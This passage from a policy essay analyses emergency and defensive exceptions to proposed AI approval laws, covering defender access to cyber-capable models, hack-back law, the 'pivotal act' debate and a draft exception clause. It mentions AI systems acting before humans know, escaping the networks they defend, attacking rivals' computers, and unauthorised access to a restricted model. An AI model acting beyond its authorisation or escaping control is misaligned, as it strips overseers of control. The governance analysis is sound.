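The ban would leave some defences untouched. Rozenshtein says the federal cybersecurity agency's autonomous systems already block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year, and such software would probably count as narrow. A counterattack on foreign computers might not need approval either, because O'Keefe's suggested categories are mostly domestic. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that responds to a foreign probe by disabling the attacker's air defences within three minutes, before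 any officer knows. Congress would have to add foreign military operations to O'Keefe's list to cover that case.

The tracing agent is different because it would gather intelligence inside the United States. Officials could leave the search to human analysts with narrow tools, which would be lawful but slower. They could ask Congress for an emergency bill, but the intruders would keep spreading even if both chambers passed it the same day. They could also call the search a test, but that is the abuse O'Keefe wants the definition of testing to prevent.

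The president might instead order the department to use the agent and claim a constitutional power to do so. Abraham Lincoln made a similar claim when he spent money without authorisation during the Civil War, and Rozenshtein notes that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies. A statute without an exception could therefore lead the executive to act outside it, with no agreed limits on what the agent collects or how long it runs.

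Congress could deal with much of this through O'Keefe's own procedure. It could approve the agent before any attack, for use only against an intrusion into critical infrastructure, and require the department to notify Congress immediately and switch the agent off after 72 hours. That would work for systems officials have already tested and attacks somebody has foreseen. A model released the week before an attack would still need a vote or a provision for ratification afterwards.

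### Gridlock and expertise

O'Keefe thinks the strongest objection is that Congress may be unable to do this job. If 5% of the 1,818 AI uses that agencies have deployed or are piloting fell within a protected category and were too general to count as narrow, Congress would have to consider about 91 proposals. It could put them into the defence and intelligence bills it has to pass every year, but a proposal that just missed one bill might wait a year for the next.

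That delay has drawbacks. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the government is already falling behind the private sector in its use of AI. Forethought supports stronger safeguards but accepts that rules may slow adoption, and it points out that protecting a democracy does little good if that democracy can't survive foreign competition.

O'Keefe replies that automating the executive without much stronger oversight would be disastrous. He adds that early Congresses decided the number of troops and even their daily rations, and that Congress still takes a close interest in major weapons purchases. These precedents show that legislators can handle detail, but a weapon stays in service for decades and a leading AI model may be out of date within months. If an agency could replace the model inside an approved system without another vote, Congress's approval would cover models it had never examined.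 Requiring a vote for each replacement would often leave the government using old models.

Party politics could make approval too easy as well as too hard. A Congress controlled by the president's party might pass whatever the president proposed. If the other party later won control, it would need the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to repeal the approval. An expiry date would shift the burden to the president, who would have to ask Congress again. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems, but there is a good case for putting one in every approval.

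Most members of Congress also know little about AI. O'Keefe would give them a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), modelled partly on the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress no longer funds. CAIRO would have some shared non-partisan staff and separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that each party had experts it trusted. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be strongly protected. Staff would examine outside test results and perhaps run their own tests. O'Keefe doesn't want Congress to rely on CAISI for this, because CAISI is part of the executive branch.

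Two sets of party experts might produce two partisan answers to a technical question, so the shared staff should do the basic testing and leave the party staff to advise on whether the benefits justify the risks. O'Keefe doesn't expect the office alone to revive Congress and calls it only a possible first step.

### Vetoes and secrecy

Rozenshtein suggested congressional authorisation for powerful government AI in October 2025, seven months before O'Keefe's article, and was less hopeful about it than O'Keefe. He pointed out that any president can veto a limit on presidential power. Once a ban was in force, a veto would be of little use to the president, because deployment would require a new law. But the ban would have to pass first. Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a majority large enough to override a veto while the parties are so polarised, and O'Keefe does not offer a solution.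 Forethought's suggestion of using the annual defence and intelligence bills might help, since a president would have to veto the whole bill to stop the ban.

A president who couldn't prevent the ban could still interpret it narrowly, for instance by classifying a general-purpose agent as a special-purpose one. Courts might also limit the ban, because it is unclear how far Congress can regulate the systems a president uses to run the executive branch.

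Secrecy is harder to deal with. Outsiders struggle to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, and national security secrecy can prevent them from examining it at all. *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode about a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, discusses this problem. O'Keefe would give CAIRO security-cleared staff and secure computers, which should be enough to review a classified system that the president submits for approval. These measures wouldn't reveal a system that the president had decided to hide, and AI might by then have replaced the employees who would once have reported it.

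Congress would therefore need its own ways of finding out. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of the government's AI use, automatic alerts to a committee or court about suspicious behaviour, and stronger protection for whistleblowers who talk to Congress. An agency could falsify a log, but it would be harder to falsify several independent records without anyone noticing.

Forethought's worst case is a coup in which a commander uses military AI to take control of the country. Criminal penalties would hardly deter someone who expected to control the courts afterwards. Congress could instead refuse to approve any military system that lacks technical limits, such as a cap on the autonomous force that one person can command, or a requirement that several people authorise an attack. Whoever ran the system might still remove those limits, so Congress would need to know who could change the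 software and how many people would have to approve a change.

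## The case for acting first in defence

Prior approval won't restrain criminals and hostile intelligence services, because they won't apply for it. Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws may therefore delay the people who would fix those flaws more than the people who would exploit them. Supporters of acting first conclude that defenders should be able to use such a model before officials clear it.

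How much a review sets defenders back depends on how long their lead would last. Suppose attackers will get a comparable model T months after a developer finishes its own, and a review takes d months. Defenders then have T − d months to find and fix flaws before attackers catch up. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* reports that Lee Klarich, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven attacks became normal. If T is four months, defenders have three months left after a one-month review and one month left after a three-month review.

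### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic believed it had such a lead in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the access that the company instead announced on 7 April for 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It had discussed the model with US officials, but no law required it to get their permission.

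In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many as had Mythos at the time.

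Anthropic widened access again in August through cybersecurity companies, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since 6 October, defenders have been able to apply for one of the three levels of access set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
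| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking flaws | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

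Applicants must prove who they are and secure their accounts, and the two higher levels also require background checks on staff. Anthropic generally keeps records of what users do to check for misuse.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, works similarly. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that normally screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. In the company's own test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 2%. This gap matters because many defenders had run into frequent refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

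OpenAI checks users' identity, monitors their work and makes individuals log in with a hardware security key. Firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike can use the models on a customer's behalf, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that the customer doesn't get direct access. The company has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks and others with little money.

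OpenAI and Anthropic both decide who gets their strongest tools, although OpenAI argued in an earlier post, quoted by CyberScoop, that it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Defenders already need permission from a company with its own commercial interests, and a government licence would add a second permission.

Anthropic's controls also failed on the first day. Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos on 7 April, partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. They had access before the federal government's cybersecurity agency did (Tech Brew, 2026). The group reportedly didn't use it for hacking, but someone with worse motives could have used the same route. A developer that plans around a four-month lead may therefore have a much shorter one.

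### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" and said Mythos had found one confirmed flaw, of low severity, in 178,000 lines of code.

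Fixing vulnerabilities has been much slower than finding them, especially in open-source software. OpenAI is working on open-source repairs through Patch the Planet, which it runs with the security firm Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives later totals.

| Open-source flaws | Reported or identified | Known fixes | Share fixed |
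|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws only, 22 May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic, all flaws, 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, early October | 858 | 143 | 17% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, and Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers don't announce. Even so, the share of flaws known to be fixed did not rise over more than five months of work, although a serious flaw takes only two weeks on average to patch. False alarms probably explain little of this, because outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. The maintainers are short of time, and some have asked the company to send reports more slowly.

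The harm a government review would do to defence depends partly on how quickly defenders can repair their software. If officials had held Mythos back for a month in April, defenders would have lost about a month of repairs. Holding back the next model would do less damage in open-source software, where maintainers already have more than 4,000 reports with no known fix. A company that repairs its own code quickly, as Mozilla did, would lose more.

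### Whether defence gained more than attack

The best evidence for staged access is that attackers have so far used few of the flaws found with AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, covering the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. Only one of the 14 came from Project Glasswing. Garrity concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

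His figures don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found on their own. The total number of exploited flaws is also rising. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google counted 141 from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the year would end with about 212, two-thirds more than the year before. Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth comes from flaws already made public, possibly because attackers use AI to study each fix and attack people who haven't installed it. In one case, a defensive AI agent found a flaw, and attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure.

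Defenders can also damage their own systems by acting too quickly. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year in November, more than double the 2025 total. Outages that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration suggested that rushed fixes were breaking systems.

Staged access looks better on balance than either immediate public release or withholding the model entirely. But that is a weak argument for skipping approval. Several partners had used Mythos for weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic had time to ask for approval. A law could let officials approve access for named defenders within days and reserve the long review for public release. If officials missed the short deadline, the narrow release could go ahead, because a developer that keeps the weights can end access at any time.

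### Striking back during an attack

Even a two-day approval would come too late for a company already under attack. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Marimo, a programming tool, 9 hours and 41 minutes after its disclosure. A company under attack can still use any model that officials have already cleared, so an exception helps only if an uncleared model would do much better.

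Victims most need to act quickly on their own networks, where American law already allows a good deal of self-help. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and it covers practically every machine on the internet. The act has no exception for victims, so a company that follows its stolen files onto the thief's server risks prosecution for the same offence as the thief. The Justice Department advises victims against doing this. The server may also be abroad, where another country's criminal law applies.

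Tom Graves, a Republican representative from Georgia, tried to change this with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which he introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. Neither bill became law. They would have let companies put a beacon in their files that reported its location if someone stole them. They would also have given the victim of a persistent intrusion a defence against criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer for any of three purposes:

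- to identify the attacker for the police
- to disrupt the continuing attack on its own network
- to watch the attacker's methods so that it could improve its defences

The victim could not destroy other people's data, recklessly cause physical injury or financial loss, or endanger public health or safety. Before acting, the victim had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for an acknowledgement, but didn't need the FBI's consent. Graves's bills were therefore closer to notification than to prior approval. American owners could still sue if the victim damaged their computers. The victim's legal protection would have expired after two years.

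Critics worried first about misattribution. Attackers usually work through machines they have taken over, so the computer an attack comes from may belong to a hospital or a school. They also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code resembling North Korean malware, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

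AI would make such mistakes more frequent, even if each strike were less likely to hit the wrong computer. A human team that strikes back ten times a year and picks the wrong computer 5% of the time enters an innocent party's machine about once every two years. An AI agent with the same error rate that strikes back 1,000 times a year would do so 50 times. Striking the right computer can also cause problems. If Hugging Face had broken into the machines behind the July attack on it, it might have entered the systems of OpenAI, which never intended to attack anyone.

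The second worry was escalation. If an American company breaks into a server that turns out to belong to a foreign army, that army may assume the US government ordered the break-in. It might then retaliate against targets unconnected to the company. Two AI systems could also exchange several rounds of attacks before any official knew there was a dispute.

Supporters of the bills replied, correctly, that the police can't investigate every intrusion. But American courts can authorise some forceful defences. In April 2021 a Texas court let the FBI remove hackers' access tools from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States without first telling the owners. The court acted about five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the underlying flaws. That is slow for an attack that spreads by the hour, although judges can approve urgent warrants much faster.

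A defensive exception for AI should therefore allow an uncleared model to run only on systems whose owners agree, and its use should be ratified within a few days. The harm from a mistake would then fall mainly on people who had accepted the risk, though a model that can fight off an intruder might also get out of the network it was defending and harm others.

### The dispute over a pivotal act

A developer that wants to respond to a rival has months to ask for approval. Its fear of the rival may still be reasonable, since OpenAI had a model that the White House considered similar to Mythos less than three months after Anthropic announced it. But a lead that short has little lasting value unless the leader uses it to stop the others, which is an extreme step to argue for.

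Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Computer chips are everywhere and better algorithms keep spreading, so once the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, he expects about five others to be able to within two years. A careful leader that holds back gains only that much time before a careless developer goes ahead. He concludes that someone must use a powerful AI to carry out a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic one.

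Eliezer Yudkowsky's example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train models. He uses it to show how much power such an act would need and does not recommend it. He also argues that no weak version would work, because any AI able to stop every rival would itself be dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong. Since he thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe, his argument doesn't justify any company in trying. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international halt instead.

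Two months before *AGI Ruin*, Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that merely planning such an act does harm. A laboratory that expects a competitor to shut it down by force has good reason to hurry and to stop sharing safety research. The plan also damages trust inside the laboratory making it, because employees must worry about who will control a system built to overpower everyone else.

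A plan to act first can add to the danger that seems to justify it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if no developer plans a pivotal act. One developer then makes a plan, its rivals find out and speed up, and the risk rises to 30%. If carrying out the act has a 25% risk, the developer is right that acting is now safer than waiting. But everyone would have been safer if it had never made the plan.

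Critch also denies that the only alternative to one laboratory acting alone is disaster. A developer with a very capable AI could use it to show governments how dangerous the technology is and to help them enforce limits. This would be far more legitimate than attacking competitors. People who share Yudkowsky's pessimism doubt that governments would respond in time. In the summer of 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's models within three days of their release, which gives Critch some support. But the government acted clumsily and could restrain only companies within its reach.

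Even if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, a defensive exception should not cover a pivotal act, such as disabling rivals' computers. A developer prepared to do that would hardly wait for a licensing law to allow it, and its rivals would know from the exception what to expect. Ordinary approval should apply to the milder claim that a company must release a model because a competitor is about to. The review would at least make the company produce its evidence about the competitor.

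### Defence agencies outside AI law

Armed forces and intelligence agencies often need no exception, because AI law doesn't apply to them. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

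The European exclusion is based on the EU's treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The act's preamble adds that international law is a better framework for military AI. Governments also favour such exclusions because they don't want to describe secret systems to a civilian regulator, or to wait for approval while an enemy goes ahead without it.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption in Article 2(3). The act doesn't apply to a system that an army uses to find targets in drone footage, but it does apply if the police borrow that system to search for suspects, even for a week. The act also covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

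An exclusion differs from an exception in what triggers it and in what happens afterwards. Suppose a defence ministry uses an uncleared model to stop an intrusion. Under an exception with ratification, it would have to show that there was an attack, report what the model did and stop using it if approval didn't come in time. Under an exclusion, the AI law would let the ministry use the model in peacetime for as long as it liked, and the AI regulator would have no right to ask why, though other laws might still restrain the ministry.

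If Congress copied the European exclusion into an American licensing law, a developer that failed to get a licence could still supply the model to the military. Soldiers would then be using a system that civilian officials had judged too dangerous to release. Congress could exempt the military from public disclosure and from civilian licensing, but still require secure storage of the weights and reports of serious incidents to a committee with security clearance.

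## Whether emergency exceptions stay narrow

A defensive exception written for attacks on hospitals could end up covering ordinary product launches. Whether it does depends partly on how the law defines an emergency and on what people gain by claiming one. Lawmakers have written emergency exceptions for nuclear reactors, wiretaps, weapons, medicines and pesticides, and some of these have become routine while others have stayed rare.

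Any such exception has seven parts:

- the trigger, meaning the facts that must exist before anyone can use it
- who may invoke it
- the acts it permits
- reporting
- the time limit
- ratification
- the consequence of misuse

A weak rule in one part of an emergency exception can undo a strict rule in another. A strict trigger achieves little if the person who wants the exception decides alone whether the facts meet it, and nobody else hears about the decision. If the same person can declare a new emergency on the fourth day, a three-day limit does little to restrict the exception.

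### Seven existing clauses

The first clause in the table is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), which lets reactor operators depart from their licences. The second is in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which normally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence. Two more are in the European Union's AI Act. Article 5(3) covers police use of live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. Article 46(2) covers high-risk AI systems that have not completed the required checks.

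The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency. Section 18 of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt state and federal agencies from pesticide rules. The table shows the "crisis" exemption, which an agency can invoke itself.

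| Clause | Trigger | Who may invoke it | Permitted acts | Reporting | Time limit | Ratification | If refused or misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule | Immediate need to protect the public, and no adequate lawful step is apparent | Plant staff, with a licensed senior operator's approval | Reasonable departure from the licence | To the NRC within an hour | The emergency itself | None | Ordinary enforcement |
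| FISA | No time to get an order, but grounds for one exist | Attorney General | Wiretaps | To a judge when surveillance is authorised | Seven days | Court order | Wiretap stops, and the government generally can't use the results |
| AI Act, Art. 5(3) | Justified urgency, for one of a few listed purposes | Police | Live biometric identification | To two regulators | 24 hours to request approval | Judge or independent authority | Police stop and delete the results |
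| AI Act, Art. 46(2) | Urgent public security need or imminent threat to life | Police or civil protection | Use of an unchecked high-risk system | Through the request for approval | Request "without undue delay" | Market regulator | Users stop and discard the results |
| Directive 3000.09 | Urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Skipping senior review, but not legal review | None in the waiver clause | None | None | None stated |
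| Emergency medicines | Declared emergency, serious illness, possible benefit, no adequate alternative | FDA, after the Health Secretary's declaration | Supply of an unapproved product or use | Side effects, as a condition | Until the declaration ends | Ordinary approval to stay on sale | FDA revokes |
| FIFRA crisis exemption | Urgent, non-routine pest problem with no time for review | State or federal agency | Unapproved use of a pesticide | To the EPA | 15 days, or longer if the agency applies | EPA decision | EPA revokes |

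Most of these triggers describe an urgent situation with no good alternative, so their wording alone can't explain why agencies use some clauses much more than others.

### Exceptions that save no work

The NRC's rule, adopted in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island, lets an operator who meets a problem the licence doesn't cover act to protect the public before explaining the decision. The senior operator who approves the step can lose their personal federal licence. Most plants appear to go for years without using the rule, though the exact rate of use is hard to state because the NRC publishes reports of individual events.

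Nuclear operators have a financial reason to stretch the emergency exception. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, so its operator may want to claim an emergency to avoid a shutdown. But the exception applies only when no adequate lawful step is apparent, and shutting down is usually a lawful way to protect the public. The same test would help in an AI law, because a developer could not use an uncleared model if a cleared one would be adequate.

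FISA shows how quickly use of an emergency exception can grow even when the conditions for invoking it stay the same. Attorneys General approved 47 emergency wiretaps and searches in the 23 years before the attacks of September 2001, or about two a year. John Ashcroft, then Attorney General, told the Senate that he had signed more than 170 in 2002. Congress extended the deadline for going to court from 24 hours to 72 in December 2001, and to seven days in 2008.

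The increase doesn't prove abuse, because the government was looking for terrorists who might strike again. Emergency approvals also remained a minority in 2002, when the surveillance court approved 1,228 applications, roughly seven for every emergency approval. An emergency wiretap lets the government start listening sooner, but its lawyers must still write a full application within the deadline. If the court rejects the application, the government generally can't use what it heard, so an official with a weak case has little to gain by calling it urgent.

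But strict conditions can also lead officials to bypass the system. From October 2001 the Bush administration listened to some international calls without using FISA. After *The New York Times* revealed the programme in 2005, the Justice Department argued that even the emergency clause was too slow, because lawyers first had to establish grounds for each wiretap. That may have been a convenient excuse, but an AI law should not give anyone good grounds to make the same argument. People under attack will act without using an exception if it takes two days to invoke.

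### Exceptions that become routine

Under the ordinary version of section 18, a state asks the EPA to allow an unapproved pesticide use, usually for up to a year. EPA regulations define an emergency as an "urgent, non-routine situation". The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that campaigns against many pesticides, counted 78 exemptions in six years for one insecticide, sulfoxaflor, on cotton and sorghum. The exemptions covered more than 17.5 million acres.

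In 2015 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's approval of sulfoxaflor because the agency lacked adequate studies of its effects on bees. The exemptions let many farmers use it anyway. By 2019, according to the same group, ten of the eleven states with exemptions had received them for at least four years in a row. A pest problem that recurs for four years is hardly non-routine, though it can do serious damage each year.

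Everyone involved in these requests stood to gain. Farmers could save a crop, the manufacturer could sell its product, and state officials could help local growers. The one-year limit did little to stop repeated use because a state could apply again, and in 2006 the EPA made this easier by letting states recertify some emergencies with less paperwork in the second and third years. Congress's own auditors at the General Accounting Office had warned it in 1991 testimony that repeat exemptions could be abused.

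Emergency authorisation of medicines has a more mixed record. On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients with COVID-19. The government had accepted about 30 million donated doses, and President Trump had publicly promoted the drug. The law requires only that a product "may be effective", and the evidence for hydroxychloroquine was thin. Rick Bright, who ran the agency that requested the authorisation, later said in a whistleblower complaint that political appointees had pressed for much wider access.

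The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after 79 days. Ten days earlier, a large British trial had reported that 25.7% of patients given the drug died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of patients given usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The power to revoke worked, but only because researchers had set up a trial that could show the drug didn't help.

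The FDA made a different mistake with antibody tests. On 16 March 2020 it let companies sell them after checking the tests themselves and notifying the agency. More than 100 tests reached the market, some of them inaccurate. Seven weeks after the policy began, the FDA told manufacturers to apply for authorisation and show that their tests worked. Self-certification failed quickly because it let companies sell to the whole market once they had notified the agency.

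Still, a long exception can be worth having. The FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, more than eight months before full approval. A three-day exception would have been useless for a vaccine in a pandemic. But the authorisation relied on a large trial and a public meeting of outside experts, so it was closer to a faster review than to acting before review.

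These comparisons cover very different fields and can't be tested by experiment, but the pattern is fairly consistent. Use of emergency exceptions stayed limited where claiming an emergency saved little work and brought little profit, and where someone outside had to be told quickly. It became routine where the exception gave people something valuable and they could renew it.

### Permission in advance for fast defence

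Some attacks are too fast even for a one-hour report. For these, Directive 3000.09 gives certain defensive weapons an advance exemption from senior review. One exemption covers systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that a human operator supervises them and they select and engage only objects, such as incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun on American warships is the usual example.

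This differs from the directive's waiver for urgent military need, which has no time limit and doesn't require approval afterwards. The public record doesn't show how often the Deputy Secretary has used it. The waiver is therefore a poor model for civilian law. The advance exemption is a good model because officials can study the weapon and its limits before anyone is under attack.

Advance approval doesn't prevent mistakes about whether an attack is happening. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. Its operators fired, killing both of the aircraft's crew. Software that blocks network traffic is less dangerous, but software that mistakenly shuts down a hospital's systems could also kill people.

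An AI law could copy the advance exemption for automatic defences that act only on their owner's network. The approval body would test a model once for this use, and its owner could then run it at any time without claiming an emergency.

The two European clauses are too new to have a useful record. Article 5(3) is better drafted because police must request approval within 24 hours, whereas Article 46(2) requires a request only "without undue delay". Both require users to discard the results if the authority refuses. That rule suits facial recognition, because police shouldn't benefit from an unlawful search, but it would make no sense to remove a working security fix because the developer had used the wrong procedure to write it.

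### Exceptions in the AI bills

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor S. 5616 has an emergency or defensive exception for developers. An exception is less necessary under the FRONTIER Act because developers don't have to wait for approval. They would need one only after the Commerce Secretary issued a halt order.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives allows partial halts, so the Secretary could cut off the public but let hospitals and power companies keep using a model for defence. Orders should cover defenders' access from the start, because a developer that asked for a change could wait 14 days for an answer, about as long as the June export controls kept Mythos from some defenders.

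The bill does have two provisions on government and national security. The first excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from the bill's definition of catastrophic risk. If the Defense Department lawfully used a model in a way that could kill thousands of people, that danger would not justify a halt order. The risk that the same model might escape from its developer's servers would presumably still count. The provision has no trigger or time limit and requires no reports, so it is a standing exclusion, like the one in the EU's AI Act, rather than an emergency exception.

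The second provision is much narrower. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons can delay publishing its report on the model, but it must send the report to the Commerce Department by the time it deploys, so only the public has to wait. However, the delay has no fixed end, and the public would never see the report if every deployment of the model stayed confidential.

The Secretary's power to issue a provisional order is also an emergency exception. Its strongest safeguards are the 45-day limit, the prompt notice to Congress and the ban on a second order based on the same facts. The bill also requires a report to Congress every six months on how the Secretary has used the power.

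Other parts are weak. The official who issues the provisional order also decides whether to replace it with a final one, so ratification doesn't bring in anyone new. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones. It also sets no penalty for an official who issues an order in bad faith.

Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's order, which separates the person who asks for the order from the person who decides whether to grant it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent threat. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The same separation would be useful when a developer claims an emergency, since the developer is even less neutral than the department.

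S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, had no exception for emergencies, defence or national security, but it would still have allowed some defensive work. Because the bill didn't cover internal use, a developer could have run an unapproved model on its own computers, found a flaw in a customer's software and sent the customer a fix.

The text also didn't expressly forbid release during a review. Its criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison applied to anyone who knowingly deployed a model that officials had already prohibited. The Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation, but without them a developer might have argued that it could release a model immediately after testing and giving notice. An approval law should make clear whether developers can release a model during review, because they could otherwise use the same gap when there was no emergency.

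The published accounts of MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act don't indicate a defensive exception for developers, although summaries can leave out a short clause. SAFE's early emergency power belongs to the government. The outline from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs isn't final, so the sponsors can still add an exception. SAFE needs one more than MONITOR does because it would cover internal deployment, which might prevent a developer from using an uncleared model even on its own computers.

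### A clause for an approval law

The following draft assumes a law that requires approval for both internal deployment and release.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer may act without approval if an attack or other event is killing or seriously injuring people or disabling essential services, or if specific evidence shows that it will do so within 72 hours. No approved model or other lawful measure must be likely to work in time. A competitor's training, release or commercial success is not an emergency. |
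| Who may invoke it | The developer's emergency officer, who holds a personal licence from the approval body, and the owner of the affected system or software must both agree in writing. |
| Permitted acts | The developer may run a finished model itself or give access to people defending the affected systems. They may use it only on systems whose owners agree. The developer may not train a new model, publish weights, charge more than its costs, or use a model that the approval body has refused or excluded from this clause. |
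| Reporting | The developer must notify the approval body before it starts or, if that is impossible, within one hour. It must keep complete logs and publish a summary within 30 days, leaving out details that would help attackers. |
| Time limit | Use must stop when the emergency ends, and after 72 hours at the latest. The approval body or a judge may extend it once, by up to 14 days. |
| Ratification | The developer must apply within 24 hours of starting. The approval body must decide within 48 hours of the application. Use must stop at once if it refuses. |
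| Misuse | A reasonable mistake carries no penalty. A developer that knowingly makes a false claim must pay three times what it gained or $50 million, whichever is more, and loses the exception for two years. The officer loses the licence. Nobody may invoke the clause again on facts that the approval body has already rejected. |

The personal licence and the one-hour report come from the nuclear rule, and the duty to apply afterwards comes from FISA. The pesticide exemptions are the reason for the limit on prices, since a developer that can't profit from an exception has less reason to claim one.

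The hardest choice is what should happen if the approval body doesn't answer. Under the draft, use stops after 72 hours unless a judge extends it, so slow officials could end a defence that was working. The alternative is to let use continue until officials decide, but then a developer would benefit from their delay. The draft makes sense only if the approval body has staff on duty at night and at weekends, and if a judge can hear an urgent request within hours.

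A second difficulty is that an uncleared model may itself be dangerous. The approval body could reduce this risk when a developer applies for ordinary approval, by excluding the model from emergency use if early tests suggest that it might escape. Officials would make some mistakes, but they would decide calmly and with some evidence.

Federal agencies should follow the same clause and send copies of their reports to Congress. The law would have to name the committees that receive them. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Under the FRONTIER Act, notices go to four existing committees, which avoids that dispute but makes it easier for each committee to assume that another is reading them.

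### Closing a flaw during an attack

Suppose that at 2 am on a Saturday, intruders start using an unknown flaw in the control software of 4,000 water utilities and disable about 50 utilities an hour. A developer has a finished model partway through a 60-day review, and the company that makes the software wants the model's help.

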